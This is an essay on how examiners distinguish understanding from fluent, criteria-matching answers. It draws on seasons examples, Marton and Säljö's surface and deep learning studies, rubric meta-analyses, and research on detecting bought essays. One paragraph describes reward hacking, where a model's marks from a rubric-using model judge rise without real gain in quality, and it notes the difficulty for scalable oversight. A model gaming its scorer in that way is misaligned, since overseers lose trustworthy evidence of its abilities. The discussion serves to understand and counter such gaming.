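# Telling understanding from fluent answers that fit the marking criteria

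## What separates understanding from an answer that fits the marking criteria?

Criterion-matching means supplying what the marking criteria list, whether or not one understands it. Examiners cannot observe understanding directly, so they infer it from essays, solved problems and spoken answers. This inference fails when a candidate has learned to produce the usual signs of understanding without understanding the subject. The problem is familiar in schools and universities, but language models have made it more pressing because they write fluent answers to almost any question and developers often use written marking criteria to test and train them.

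Suppose a teacher asks a class why there are seasons. The marking criteria give one mark each for the tilt of Earth's axis, the angle of sunlight, the length of the day, and an example. Two pupils, Asha and Tom, both write that the axis leans by 23.5°, that summer sunlight strikes the ground more steeply, that summer days are longer, and that the United States has about 15 hours of daylight in late June and about 9 in late December. Both get full marks. The teacher then asks what would happen if the axis had no tilt, and which season Australia has in December. Asha says that the seasons would almost disappear and that Australia has summer. Tom guesses that it would always be winter and that December is cold everywhere.

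Asha can answer because she knows how the four items depend on one another. Lumen Learning's astronomy textbook chapter *The Seasons* explains that Earth's axis points in the same direction all year, so the northern half of the planet leans toward the Sun in June and away from it in December, and the southern half does the reverse. The half leaning toward the Sun gets more hours of daylight, and sunlight strikes it more directly. At 40° north, the noon Sun is about 73.5° above the horizon in late June and 26.5° in late December. The light falling on level ground varies with the sine of that angle, so the ground gets a little over twice as much light at noon in late June as in late December. Without the tilt, the noon Sun would be at 50° every day of the year.

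Infoplease's *Earth* gives the textbook answer to the teacher's question about an upright axis, which is that there would be no seasons and the days would always be equal in length. A very good pupil might object that a faint season would remain, in the same months for both hemispheres, because Earth's distance from the Sun varies. NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?* gives the distance as about 91.4 million miles in January and 94.5 million in July, so Earth receives some 7% more sunlight in January. A marker with only "no seasons" on the answer sheet might mark that pupil down.

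Tom is invented, but many real people are like him. In *Preservice Elementary Teachers’ Conceptions of the Causes of Seasons*, Atwood and Atwood (1996) asked 49 trainee teachers to explain the seasons in writing. Over the next two days, they asked each trainee to demonstrate the explanation using a yellow ball for the Sun and a choice of two model Earths, one upright and one tilted. Thirty-eight chose the tilted Earth. Some may have guessed (if everyone who did not know had picked at random, about 27 knew), but many clearly knew that Earth is tilted. Forty-two of the 49 still gave a wrong explanation, most often that Earth's distance from the Sun changes. Twenty-four could set up summer in a named hemisphere, but only one of them could then move the model correctly from summer to winter.

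Only one trainee had written a scientifically acceptable answer, and that trainee changed the direction of the tilt while moving the globe around the Sun. This mistake undoes the explanation. In *Exploring the reasons for the seasons using Google Earth*, De Paor, Dordevic and colleagues (2016) point out that if the axis swung round once a year, the tilt would have no effect on climate, because the height of the midday Sun would depend only on latitude. The one trainee who succeeded with the models had written that distance causes the seasons. She began her demonstration with the same error, stopped, stared at the models and corrected herself. Atwood and Atwood suspect that she learned something from the models during the demonstration. One good written answer is too few to show how often such answers hide a gap in understanding. The study is much better evidence that people can know the fact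 a rubric would list without being able to use it.

### A working definition

A usable definition is that someone understands an idea to the extent that they succeed in using it in varied ways they have not rehearsed. This definition follows *What Is Understanding?*, a chapter Perkins wrote for teachers. Perkins describes knowledge as information, and skill as routine performance, that a person can produce on demand. He calls understanding a "flexible performance capability", meaning the ability to explain, justify, extrapolate and apply what one knows in ways that go beyond routine.

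Whether a question tests understanding depends on what the person answering has already practised. A physics problem that stretches a school pupil may be routine for a graduate student. Perkins describes a teacher who introduced biological classification by asking students to sort the contents of a junk drawer at home and devise a system for them. This was a good test of understanding because the students had never done it. Perkins remarks that if they had already sorted five drawers, a sixth would have shown little. Students could also have rehearsed the teacher's two questions about the seasons, since NASA explains on its page for children that the South Pole tilts toward the Sun in December, and Lumen Learning sets a smaller tilt as a practice exercise. The problem is worse when a marker puts such questions to a language model, because its training text may well contain both the question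 and its answer.

The definition also requires using an idea in a variety of ways, because people can manage one use and fail at another. In Perkins's example, students who can explain the forces behind the Boston Tea Party in their own words may have trouble relating it to more recent protests. Understanding comes in degrees, so a single failure does not show that a student has none.

*Guessing the Teacher's Password*, an online essay about school science, gives the clearest example of what the definition excludes. A metal plate stands beside a radiator, and a teacher asks why the plate's far side is warmer than its near side. A pupil offers one of three phrases heard that term, "maybe because of heat conduction?" The theory of heat conduction gives no reason to expect the far side to be warmer, so a pupil who was using the theory would be puzzled. As this pupil uses the phrase, it would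 have fitted any observation. Asha's explanation, by contrast, rules out some observations. If Australia and Canada had summer in the same month, she would know that something was wrong with it.

The writer's sense of having understood is also a poor guide to whether they have. Philosophers of science have long worried that a bad explanation can produce that feeling as readily as a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites psychological work by Frank Keil in which people often believed they knew how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but were badly mistaken.

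Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is just flexible performance. The main rival view is that understanding is having the right mental representation, such as a picture of electric current as water flowing in pipes, and that good performance is only a symptom of it. Perkins objects that a learner can have the picture without knowing how to reason with it. He thinks that anyone who replies that "having" the picture includes being able to work with it has conceded his point. He adds that people use the grammar of their native language flexibly without an explicit model of its rules. He argues that proposing an unconscious structure that guides their performance adds little to saying that they can perform.

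That last answer seems too quick. A structure behind the performance would explain why success in ten cases makes success in the eleventh likely, which is what an examiner wants to know.

Several philosophers side broadly with Perkins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld among those who tie understanding to what a person can do with it, as when a mechanic makes sense of an unfamiliar engine. Alison Hills requires the ability to draw inferences from the link between a claim and its reason, because someone can accept on another person's word that charity is right "because we owe assistance to the very needy" and have only a dim idea of how the two are connected. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, likewise holds that one must grasp a correct explanation as well as possess it, and he treats grasping as the ability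 to recognise instances of the properties the explanation mentions. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa accept that understanding involves abilities but object that these are not special to understanding, since ordinary knowledge involves them too, though this objection does not affect the examiner's method.

Block makes a more radical objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argues that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation and still differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent, because of the processing that produces it. He describes a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would and yet has no intelligence. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, locates the machine's failing in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If Block is right about intelligence, defining understanding by performance alone is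 probably wrong too. In practice, this matters less to examiners than it may seem, because they see only a handful of a candidate's answers, and on any of these views those answers are evidence of what else the candidate would do.

### Scoring a stand-in

An assessment's construct is the quality it is meant to measure, and a proxy is a measurable feature that usually accompanies the construct and that markers score in its place. Perelman (2020) recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that Ellis Page, who first developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, made the same distinction under other names. Page's example was diction. A computer could not judge whether a word was apt, but it could count the words in an essay that were not on a list of common words, and students with better diction probably use more of these. Perelman compares proxies to a library in a private house. Full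 bookshelves on three walls suggest that the owner is well read, but a decorator could have bought the books by the foot.

Each item on the seasons rubric is such a proxy. Pupils who mention the angle of sunlight tend to understand it as long as most pupils pick up the phrase by learning the mechanism. The connection weakens once they learn the phrase because it earns a mark. Marton and Säljö, in *Approaches to Learning*, describe a related difference between students who try to memorise a text and students who look for its point, often called surface and deep approaches. Markers can sometimes see that students are writing to the criteria. Perelman cites a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which student after student tried to make their essay coherent with the same connecting words in the same order, "however", "accordingly" and "therefore".

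The alternative to a rubric is holistic marking, in which the marker reads the whole answer and gives it one grade. A rubric makes it easier for markers to agree and for students to see where they lost marks, but it also shows students what to include. A holistic marker can give credit for how the parts of an answer fit together, which is much of what Asha has and Tom lacks. But an overall impression can also rest on proxies, such as length or confident prose, and nobody has written these down for a colleague to question.

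The marker may also be a model judge, a language model that grades the output of another model or a person. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scorer rewards some more than others, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. If the scorer is a model judge with a rubric, training favours whatever earns marks. Researchers call it reward hacking when the marks rise without any gain in the quality they were meant to measure. The problem is hardest in scalable oversight, the search for methods by which people or weaker models can supervise more capable systems, because the overseer may not know the answer to the follow-up question, as the teacher did in the Australia example.

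### How full marks lose their meaning

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a proxy loses once people can match it directly. Write U for "understands" and F for "gets full marks":

P(U given F) = P(F given U) × P(U) / [P(F given U) × P(U) + P(F given not U) × P(not U)]

In a hypothetical class of 100 pupils, half understand the seasons. Full marks go to 90% of those who understand and 10% of those who don't, or 45 and 5 pupils. A pupil with full marks therefore has a 90% chance (45 in 50) of understanding. Someone then circulates the rubric and coaches the class on it, which teaches nobody the mechanism but raises the 10% to 70%. Now 35 pupils who don't understand get full marks, so the chance falls to 56% (45 in 80), barely above the 50% the teacher could have assumed before reading any answers. If coaching raised the 10% to 90%, full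 marks would give the teacher no information about who understands.

The ratio between the two rates determines how strongly a good mark indicates understanding, and it drops from 9 to about 1.3. The pupils who understand write exactly what they wrote before, but their marks are now weaker evidence of understanding because others have learned to meet the marking criteria without it.

The result also depends on how common understanding is in the group. Only about 2% of Atwood and Atwood's trainees gave an acceptable explanation on either task. In a group like that, with the same 90% and 10%, someone with full marks would have a 16% chance of understanding the subject before any coaching and about a 3% chance after it. However, the calculation ignores the possibility that real coaching may teach some people the subject.

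This kind of coaching does happen. Researchers at the testing company ETS, whom Perelman quotes, noticed that its essay-scoring software rated essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did, on a six-point scale. They suggested that one reason might be that coaching schools there have students memorise long passages, which the software would score highly but a human may recognise as somewhat off topic.

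Coaching makes full marks weaker evidence of understanding, but an unrehearsed question can make up much of the loss. Suppose 90% of the pupils who understand can say which season Australia has in December, compared with 20% of the coached pupils who do not. Of the 80 pupils with full marks, about 40 who understand and 7 who do not would answer correctly, so a pupil who passes both tests has an 85% chance of understanding. This holds only while the coaches do not know about the question.

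### Four questions about one answer

A teacher who is uneasy about a perfect answer may be asking any of four things: whether the answer is correct, whether this author produced it, whether the author understands it, and whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the author reached the answer. People often treat evidence about one of these as if it settled another, but any one can be false when the other three are true.

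| Question | A pupil who fails on this question alone |
|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | She understands the mechanism and reports her reasoning honestly, but mixes up two months and puts the northern summer in December. |
| Did this author produce it? | He hands in his sister's answer, which is correct and describes how she worked it out. He could have written it himself. |
| Does the author understand it? | She writes out a correct answer from memory and says openly that she memorised it. |
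| Does the explanation describe how the author reached the answer? | He knows that Australia has summer in December from photographs of Christmas on the beach, and then writes out a derivation from the tilt, which he also understands. |

The finished text is direct evidence only of whether the answer is correct. A check on authorship would catch the boy with his sister's homework, although he understands the seasons, and pass the girl who memorised hers, although she does not. The boy with the photographs would do well under further questioning because he understands the mechanism, but his account of how he got the answer would still be false. People can also understand something without being able to explain how they reached their answer. Native speakers can correct an ungrammatical sentence at once, but most could not state the rule they followed.

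## What happens when students learn what the questions will ask for?

Most students know roughly what an examiner will ask, and they study accordingly. Tom went wrong on the seasons only because the teacher asked something he had not prepared for. In the 1970s, Ference Marton, Roger Säljö and their colleagues at the University of Gothenburg ran experiments on how students read when they know they will be questioned. They then tried to use the questions to improve students' reading, and the results surprised them.

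### Reading for the point

Marton and Säljö gave 30 university students a newspaper article about a reform meant to bring the pass rates of Swedish universities closer to those of polytechnics. Its writer pointed out that pass rates differed greatly between groups within the universities, and argued that any action should be aimed at the groups with low pass rates, not at everyone. Each student read the article alone, with no time limit, knowing that questions would follow. An interviewer then asked what the article was about and how the student had gone about reading it.

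The students' accounts of the article fell into four levels, from A (the highest) to D. Students at level A reported that the writer wanted selective measures, and those at level B that different groups needed different measures. Students at level C reported only that measures should be taken, and so attributed to the writer the general reform that the article opposed. Those at level D reported that there were differences between groups of students, but missed that the writer was arguing for something. A level D answer is accurate but incomplete, and it would have earned credit under a rubric with a mark for "notices the differences between groups".

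A lack of background knowledge does not explain well why readers mistook an argument for a description, because the researchers had chosen a simply written article about a reform that people were widely debating. Differences in ability do not explain it well either. Some students were no doubt brighter than others, but the text was not demanding.

The interviews suggested a simpler answer, that the students who missed the point had not been looking for it. They had concentrated on the text itself and tried to memorise it. One felt rushed, although there was no time limit, and worried so much about remembering each sentence that the sentences were forgotten. Other students had asked themselves what the writer was getting at and whether the conclusion really followed. They did not try to memorise the article, but they remembered it very well. Marton and Säljö sorted the interviews by these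 two ways of reading and compared them with the levels.

| What the student took from the article | Surface | Unclear | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Selective measures should be taken | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B. Differential measures should be taken | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| C. Measures should be taken | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| D. There are differences between groups | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 9 |

None of the 14 surface readers reached level A, and only one reached level B. All nine deep readers reached one of these top two levels. Even if all seven unclear cases had been surface readers, only a third of surface readers would have reached the top two levels.

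A more serious worry is how the researchers arrived at the categories. They admit they were looking for differences in how students described their reading that would match differences in what the students had understood. Someone who knows which students missed the point may be quicker to hear a surface approach in their interviews. The students also described their reading in the same session in which they answered questions about the article, and a student who had done badly on the questions might well remember the reading as a struggle to memorise. Chance is unlikely to explain the match, since shuffling the 23 classifiable students at random would put every deep reader in the top two levels only about once in 80,000 tries.

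Marton and Säljö reply that other researchers have since confirmed the connection several times, including in studies that assessed the reading and the outcome independently. They cite work by Watkins and by van Rossum and Schenk. Studies with independent assessments are stronger evidence than the agreement of their colleague Lennart Svensson. He analysed the same interviews separately and agreed with them on 29 of the 30 outcomes and 25 of the 30 ways of reading, but he inferred how students had read mainly from what they remembered, so his two judgements were not independent either.

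According to Marton and Säljö, the time students spend on a text, their notes and their underlining are not consistently related to how well they understand it, so an observer in the room would have learned little about their understanding.

### Asking for the signs of depth

A teacher might hope to produce deep reading by asking everyone the questions that deep readers ask themselves. Marton tried this with 30 students on a course that combined politics, economics and sociology. He divided them at random into two groups and gave both the first chapter of a politics textbook that they were about to study anyway. One group just read the chapter, while the other also answered questions between its five sections. For each section, they had to mark off the sub-sections, summarise each one in a sentence or two, explain how they were related, and then summarise the whole section.

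The students who answered these questions retained less. Marton tested both groups immediately after reading and again, on average, more than two months later, and three raters scored the answers independently. On the first test, the raters' combined counts of correct items averaged 34.5 for the group with the questions and 45.7 for the group without them, or about 11.5 and 15 per rater. On the second test, the combined counts averaged 21.0 and 30.2, or about 7 and 10 per rater.

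Marton and Säljö explain that the questions were too predictable. Students knew they would have to divide, summarise and relate the parts of every section, so they read in a way that let them mention what each part contained without going into what it said. The questions were meant to help students understand the chapter, but answering them became the goal, which Marton saw as an example of "the common human experience of transformation of means into ends".

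The scores alone do not prove that account. The test measured how much students remembered, not how well they understood, and stopping to answer questions may have hurt their memory by interrupting them. The groups were also small, with 15 students each. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that copying the habits of deep readers is enough to gain their benefits, since students who did so mechanically remembered less than students whom Marton left alone.

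Another experiment gave students less information. They could learn what kind of question to expect, but not the exact wording. Säljö ran it with 40 students for his doctoral thesis, *Qualitative differences in learning as a function of the learner's conception* (1975). According to the abstract of *On Qualitative Differences in Learning—II*, two groups of 20 first-year students read three sections of a textbook, and each group received a different type of question after the first two. One group had to recall names, percentages, terminology and lists of causes. The other had to show how the conclusions followed from the argument and judge whether the reasoning was consistent. Säljö also asked this second group to say what they remembered of each section and summarize it briefly. After the final section, both groups received both types of question.

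Most students reported adapting to the questions they had been asked. The group with factual questions adopted a surface approach, as Säljö had expected. In the group with questions about reasoning, only about half understood what he was asking for. The others prepared for the most obvious task, the summary. At the end they could summarise the text but could not show that they understood it.

Marton and Säljö use the term "technification" for when students turn work meant to require thought into a routine for satisfying the visible demand. This becomes possible once the demand is so predictable that a shallow reading will meet it. Marton and Säljö do not treat it as laziness or cheating. People economise on effort when they know what they will be asked, and the students in both experiments had good reason to think they were doing what the researchers wanted.

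Säljö could tell the two halves of his group apart because some of his final questions went beyond the summary. A marker with only the summaries would have had much less evidence for separating them. The study also gives a reason to tell students more about what they will be asked to do. Many of those who went wrong had misread what was required, and telling them plainly that they would have to assess the argument might have led some of them to do so.

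### Symptoms and causes

Marton and Säljö conclude that the signs of a deep approach come from a student's basic attitude to learning from texts, and that a teacher cannot produce this attitude by requiring the signs. Students who choose to sum up an argument usually do it because they want to know what the argument is. Once a teacher requires a summary from everyone, students write it whether they want to know or not. The requirement may not make anyone more curious, and the teacher can no longer use the summaries to identify the students who already were. Similarly, once the whole class has seen the rubric, a teacher can no longer use full-mark answers on the seasons to identify the students who understand the topic.

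The attitude seems to depend partly on what students think learning is. Van Rossum and Schenk asked 69 students what they thought learning was and gave them an argumentative text to read. Of the 29 who described learning as gaining more knowledge or as memorising, 25 took a surface approach to the text. Of the 25 who described it as finding meaning or as understanding reality, 23 took a deep approach. The correlation doesn't show whether the view of learning or the approach came first, but it would explain why students in the same experiment thought the same questions demanded different things.

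Raising the stakes does not reliably help. In an experiment by Fransson, students read a text about the examination system in a university's education department. Some belonged to that department and so had a reason to care, while others studied sociology. Fransson told half of each group that they would have to report on the text aloud in front of a visible video camera, but in the end everyone wrote down what they remembered instead.

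The camera did not frighten everyone, and some students without one were nervous anyway. How students felt mattered more than which group they were in. Among those who had not been told about the camera, every student who was interested and free of anxiety read deeply, while every student who felt threatened, anxious and uninterested read superficially. A teacher who announces a daunting examination to make students think harder may therefore lead them to memorise more.

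### From one article to a whole course

Richardson (2015), in *Approaches to Learning or Levels of Processing*, argues that many writers wrongly credit Marton and Säljö's first 1976 article, *On Qualitative Differences in Learning*, with discovering deep and surface approaches to academic study. The article described two levels of processing in experiments where students read and recalled set texts, but it did not discuss whether these levels had any counterpart in everyday study. Its abstract also refers to levels of processing among students who read passages of prose. Richardson names a different 1976 paper by Marton as the only correct source for the wider claim, and he traces the confusion to what Marton and Säljö wrote later.

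An answer that shows a surface approach to one task is not enough to label the student a surface learner. A student who combs one newspaper article for facts may read the next text quite differently. Within a few sections of a textbook, Säljö's questions had changed the way many of his students read.

Marton and Säljö report separate evidence from ordinary courses. When students described their everyday studying in interviews, the same two approaches appeared in a milder form. One student had read the course books in the way "that's typical for what you do when you study for an exam", trying to get in as much basic knowledge as possible. The term "approach" owes much to Noel Entwistle, who led a research programme on student learning at Lancaster University. He found "processing" too narrow because it left out what the student was trying to achieve.

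Entwistle and his colleagues also described a third, strategic approach, in which students aim for the highest possible grade. They organise their time carefully, find out what the examiner rewards, and read for meaning or for reproduction depending on which will earn more marks. The psychologist John Biggs described a similar pattern and called it "achieving". A strategic student who is asked to evaluate an argument may understand it better than a classmate who reads out of idle interest, but the same student will collect references if the examiner counts them. The approach produces understanding only when the questions require it, and in its extreme form it leads to coaching for essay-scoring software.

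Examiners often set questions that students can answer without understanding the material. Svensson found that first-year students who looked for the overall meaning of their course books tended to do better in examinations, but he thought the connection was indirect. Reading without understanding is boring, so students who read that way tend to do less work. In certain subjects at least, those who worked long hours anyway did as well as students who read for meaning. A good grade in those subjects may therefore reflect persistence as much as understanding. Physics students can also calculate correct answers without grasping the concepts.

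Memorised phrasing is also poor evidence that a student doesn't understand. Researchers had been puzzled by Chinese students who seemed to memorise intensively yet understood the material well. Secondary school students in Hong Kong told Marton and his colleagues that they tried to understand the material first and then memorised what they had understood. British students revising for their final examinations did something similar. A marker who recognises a sentence from the textbook therefore needs other evidence to tell whether the student understands it.

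### Can students imitate structure?

One way round the problem is to stop counting what an answer contains and to grade how its parts fit together. Biggs and Kevin Collis proposed a scheme for this in 1982 called the SOLO taxonomy, short for Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome. It has five levels, which the question about the seasons can illustrate:

- A prestructural answer misses the point, for instance by explaining that it gets cold because winter has come.
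- A unistructural answer makes one relevant point, such as the tilt of the axis.
- A multistructural answer lists several relevant points without connecting them.
- A relational answer connects them, by explaining that the tilt gives whichever hemisphere leans toward the Sun both steeper sunlight and longer days.
- An extended abstract answer carries the principle beyond the question, perhaps to work out what the seasons would be like on a planet tipped on its side.

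This is an improvement on a checklist. It resembles Svensson's line between levels B and C in the newspaper experiment, which separated students who had grasped how the article's facts supported its conclusion from those who had not. But a SOLO grade describes only the answer. Asha and Tom listed the same facts, so both would get the same multistructural grade, although Asha could have connected the facts if the teacher had asked her to. Biggs and Collis distinguished the structure of a response, which a marker can see, from the learner's cognitive structure, which they called hypothetical.

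Students can imitate structure. If the textbook contains a good relational explanation, a student can memorize it almost as easily as a list. Students can also pick up the usual connecting words without understanding how the ideas connect. The sentence "Earth's axis is tilted, which makes summer days longer, and the longer days make the sunlight steeper" has the form of a relational answer, but its last step is false. The tilt causes both the longer days and the steeper sunlight, and neither causes the other.

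A student who imitates understanding by connecting the points takes a risk that one who only lists them avoids, because connecting them means deciding which depends on which, and the student may get this wrong. Only a marker who knows the subject and follows each step will notice the mistake. A marker who looks for "which makes" and "therefore" will give the false sentence a high grade. Marton's experiment is a warning here too, because he asked his students directly how the sub-sections of the chapter were related, and they still found a superficial way to meet this demand for relational structure.

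### Giving students the criteria

With a published rubric, students don't have to guess what the examiner wants, but critics fear that it makes technification official policy. In *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress*, Torrance, Colley and colleagues (2005) investigated this in British sixth forms, colleges, workplaces and adult education. They interviewed 237 learners and 95 people who ran or carried out assessments, including tutors, employers and senior staff of the bodies that award qualifications.

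Clearer criteria helped many learners stay on their courses and gain qualifications. Working from the criteria, tutors coached candidates for examinations and commented on one draft after another. They also asked trainees leading questions while observing them at work, and pointed out which evidence belonged in a portfolio. Torrance and colleagues accept that this made candidates more likely to succeed, but ask "succeed at what?" They warn that "criteria compliance" may replace learning. In *Assessment as learning*, Torrance (2007) describes a drift from assessment of learning, through assessment for learning, to assessment as learning, in which meeting the requirements dominates the whole learning experience.

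Interviews on this scale are good evidence of what tutors and learners do. A trainee who answers a leading question has given the assessor very little evidence of competence, whether or not the criteria are public. But the study cannot show that learners understood less than they would have with vaguer criteria, under which some of them would probably have dropped out and learned less. It is also hard to separate the effect of the criteria from that of so much coaching, or of the official pressure on colleges to produce results. Torrance and colleagues regard that pressure as the ultimate cause.

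Royce Sadler, a specialist in university assessment, has more fundamental doubts, which Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*. He holds that no list of separate criteria, however long and carefully chosen, can represent an experienced assessor's judgement of a whole piece of work. He would have assessors begin without a list and name the qualities that matter as they meet them in the work. He also thinks that students cannot learn a standard from a verbal description and have to develop a sense of quality by repeatedly judging real pieces of work.

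Students can follow the criteria too well, as Torrance describes, even when they cannot understand them, as Sadler describes. A criterion such as "uses appropriate examples" makes it clear that examples are needed but doesn't help students decide which ones are appropriate. A student can therefore include examples as required but, without enough knowledge of the subject, choose unsuitable ones.

Jonsson and colleagues answer that critics of rubrics rely mainly on anecdote and personal experience. This is too dismissive of a study with more than 300 interviews, but few critics have compared students who had a rubric with students who did not. Researchers who favor rubrics have made many such comparisons. In 2023 Jonsson and the same colleagues pooled 54 of them, from 21 studies, in a meta-analysis and found that rubrics raised academic performance by 0.45 standard deviations. An effect of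 that size puts the average student with a rubric about two-thirds of the way up a group without one. In the 12 studies that also tested students beforehand, students with rubrics improved by 0.38 standard deviations more than those without.

Individual results vary widely. The 15 stronger studies that Jonsson and colleagues used for their 2025 review report 40 effects, ranging from −0.25 to 1.62. In the more successful studies, someone usually explained what the rubric meant and how to use it, and students wrote a draft, assessed it or received feedback, and revised it. In one of the least successful, the teachers just posted the rubric in an online discussion forum. Sadler could fairly cite this as support for his view that a written description is not enough. But it is also evidence against his stronger claim that trying to write criteria down is fundamentally flawed, because students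 did better when teachers worked through the written criteria with them.

The results most relevant to understanding come from science lessons. In Bohlin's study, ten-year-olds had to explain, among other things, whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals. Their rubric required science words, a complete answer, a number of details and an answer that made sense. In Brewer's study, older pupils wrote about science with a rubric that required them to restate the question, give suitable examples and detail, and give the reader "full understanding". Teachers in both studies explained the rubrics, and pupils received feedback and revised their work, but the effects were close to zero and slightly negative. Jonsson and colleagues think that the rubrics covered the form of a good answer but gave no guidance on the science, which was different in every task.

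This explanation leaves a puzzle, because markers used the same rubric to help score Bohlin's pupils. If it rewarded only form, pupils who had practised with it should have gained marks by adding science words and details, whatever they knew about sugar. Perhaps the markers considered the science when judging whether an answer made sense, or perhaps the pupils were too young to exploit the rubric. Either way, giving pupils a rubric does not automatically raise their marks, even when markers use the same rubric.

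Where marks did rise, the reason is often unclear. Students who receive a rubric, write an essay and get a higher mark from someone using the same rubric may have become better writers, or they may only have learned to supply what the rubric lists. The 2023 meta-analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations. It examined 11 possible reasons for the differences between studies, including the students' ages, the number of criteria and the quality of the research, but not whether markers had scored the work with the rubric that the students had been given. It is even unclear how the single study of structural engineering in the 2025 review measured its outcome, because Jonsson and colleagues describe it in one place as a test of acquired knowledge and in another as an evaluation by rubric.

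How much this matters depends on the skill. In one of the successful studies, by Heidi Andrade and colleagues, primary school pupils underlined a phrase in the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion", and then marked where their own draft did so. If it didn't, they wrote themselves a reminder to add it. This trains pupils to match criteria, and there is little wrong with that, because adding a clearly stated opinion to an essay that lacks one improves the essay. Most of the research on rubrics concerns writing tasks of this sort, so its encouraging average is much weaker evidence about whether a pupil who mentions dissolving understands why crushed sugar dissolves faster.

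A better experiment would score students on two tasks. Researchers would give a rubric to a randomly chosen half of the students, and markers who did not know which students had it would use it to score everyone's work. Everyone would then do a transfer task, which needs the same idea in a form that nobody has rehearsed. Students with the rubric would have learned something about the subject if they did better on both tasks, but only about the rubric if they did better on just the first.

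Because teachers cannot run an experiment for every assignment, Jonsson and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, writing rubrics that apply to several similar tasks. Students can then know the criteria without knowing the task, and an answer learned by heart will seldom fit. But they can still learn a routine, as Marton's students did. His four questions would have suited almost any textbook chapter, and the students found a way to answer them without taking in the chapter's content. Säljö's questions about whether an argument was coherent were harder to answer by routine. About half of his students studied the reasoning in response, and the other half could not answer the questions.

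## Can markers recognise work that the student did not write?

Some students memorise a chapter to satisfy an examiner, and others pay someone to meet the criteria for them. Essay mills are businesses that write assignments to order, and universities call it contract cheating when a student hands in such work. Researchers who buy essays know where they came from, an advantage that most evidence about understanding lacks. They can mix the bought essays with students' own work, give them all to experienced markers and count the markers' mistakes.

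### Buying an essay

In *Contract cheating in UK higher education*, Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018) approached five essay mills as "Ryan", an invented management student who needed 2,000 words on branding. The order forms had a field for the grade he wanted, and higher grades, longer essays and tighter deadlines cost more. The researchers paid £250 for an essay of upper-second standard, the second-highest class of a British degree, and £370.50 for a first. Another firm took £170 for a first-class essay and never delivered it.

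One firm offered a £5,000 guarantee against plagiarism, which carried less risk than it seems to. Universities look for plagiarism with text-matching software such as Turnitin, which compares a submission with a large store of existing texts and reports how much of it matches. This catches students who copy from a website or reuse an old essay, but a bespoke essay is new, so the software has no original to find. Turnitin matched 24% of one of Ryan's essays and 14% of the other, but no single source accounted for more than 3%. Medway and colleagues judged that neither score would have raised suspicion at their own universities.

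### Markers who were not looking

For *Ghostwriters guaranteeing grades?* (2016), Lines bought 26 history essays from 13 websites, half at undergraduate and half at master's level. Three academics marked them, believing they were helping to check that real students received consistent grades. On their average marks, 11 of the 13 undergraduate essays and 7 of the 13 master's essays passed. One essay at each level earned a high distinction, a mark above 85%, according to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016). Turnitin flagged three of the 26.

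Lines reports in Capstone Editing's *Universities Fail to Deal with the Newest Form of Plagiarism* that 24 of the ghostwritten essays contained referencing errors and only nine followed the instructions. Some ghostwriters had used a thesaurus to swap words until the sentences made no sense, and some had left gaps on the title page for the customer's details. Lines suspects that a professor with 200 papers to grade in three days attributes such flaws to carelessness.

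Ten academics who taught brand management marked both of the essays that Medway and colleagues had ordered. The upper-second essay averaged 60.3, just reaching the grade ordered, but the first-class essay averaged 59.5, well short of a first. The academics disagreed widely, giving the supposedly first-class essay marks from 50 to 85.

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith report in *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018) that nobody in either study spotted the bought work. But the markers had little opportunity to report a suspicion. Medway and colleagues asked theirs to mark each essay and give its strongest and weakest points, but didn't ask who they thought had written it. The two studies are good evidence that bought work can pass, but weaker evidence that experienced markers have no doubts about it.

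### Markers who were looking

Results were very different when researchers asked markers to look for bought work. In a pilot study, *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) paid seven experienced markers to judge the same 20 second-year psychology assignments, six of which came from essay mills. The markers caught the bought work 62% of the time (their sensitivity) and correctly left students' own work alone 96% of the time (their specificity). With so few markers, the true sensitivity could plausibly have been anywhere from 46% to 76%.

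Their larger study involved 15 markers in marketing, genetics, psychology and nutrition. Each marker judged 20 assignments, again including six bought ones, then attended a three-hour workshop and judged 20 new assignments with the same mix. The markers made 600 decisions in total.

For the workshop, the researchers picked four assignments in each subject that had misled the most markers in the first round, including at least one bought and one genuine. Markers of the same subject spent 20 minutes together on each assignment. They argued about whether a student had written it, learned the answer, and revised their notes on what might have revealed it. In the last hour, each group drew up a shared list of warning signs, which the researchers emailed to them before the second round.

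Sensitivity, the share of cheating that markers caught, rose from 58% to 82%. Specificity, the share of honest work they correctly cleared, went from 83% to 87%, a change that could be due to chance. Markers can catch more cheats simply by accusing more people, but these markers caught more without flagging more honest students.

The workshop may not account for all of the improvement. No comparison group judged both batches without attending it, so the markers may have improved through practice on the first 20 assignments, or the second batch may have been easier. The markers also knew that their mistakes would not harm any student. The researchers had to assume that the students who volunteered their assignments had written them, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

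Accuracy varied widely between subjects. Before the workshop, the marketing markers caught only 33% of the bought work, and afterwards they made no mistakes. But there were only two of them, so 33% means four correct decisions out of twelve. In second-year psychology, untrained markers correctly judged 96% of genuine work to be the student's own in the pilot, but only 79% in the larger study. A university can't use these averages to judge how far to trust its own markers.

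### How often is a flag right?

When trained markers in the larger study flagged an assignment as bought, they were right 73% of the time. This figure depends on the share of assignments that were bought. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith set that share at 30% to have enough cases to measure sensitivity, and they warn that a flag would be less reliable where cheating is rarer.

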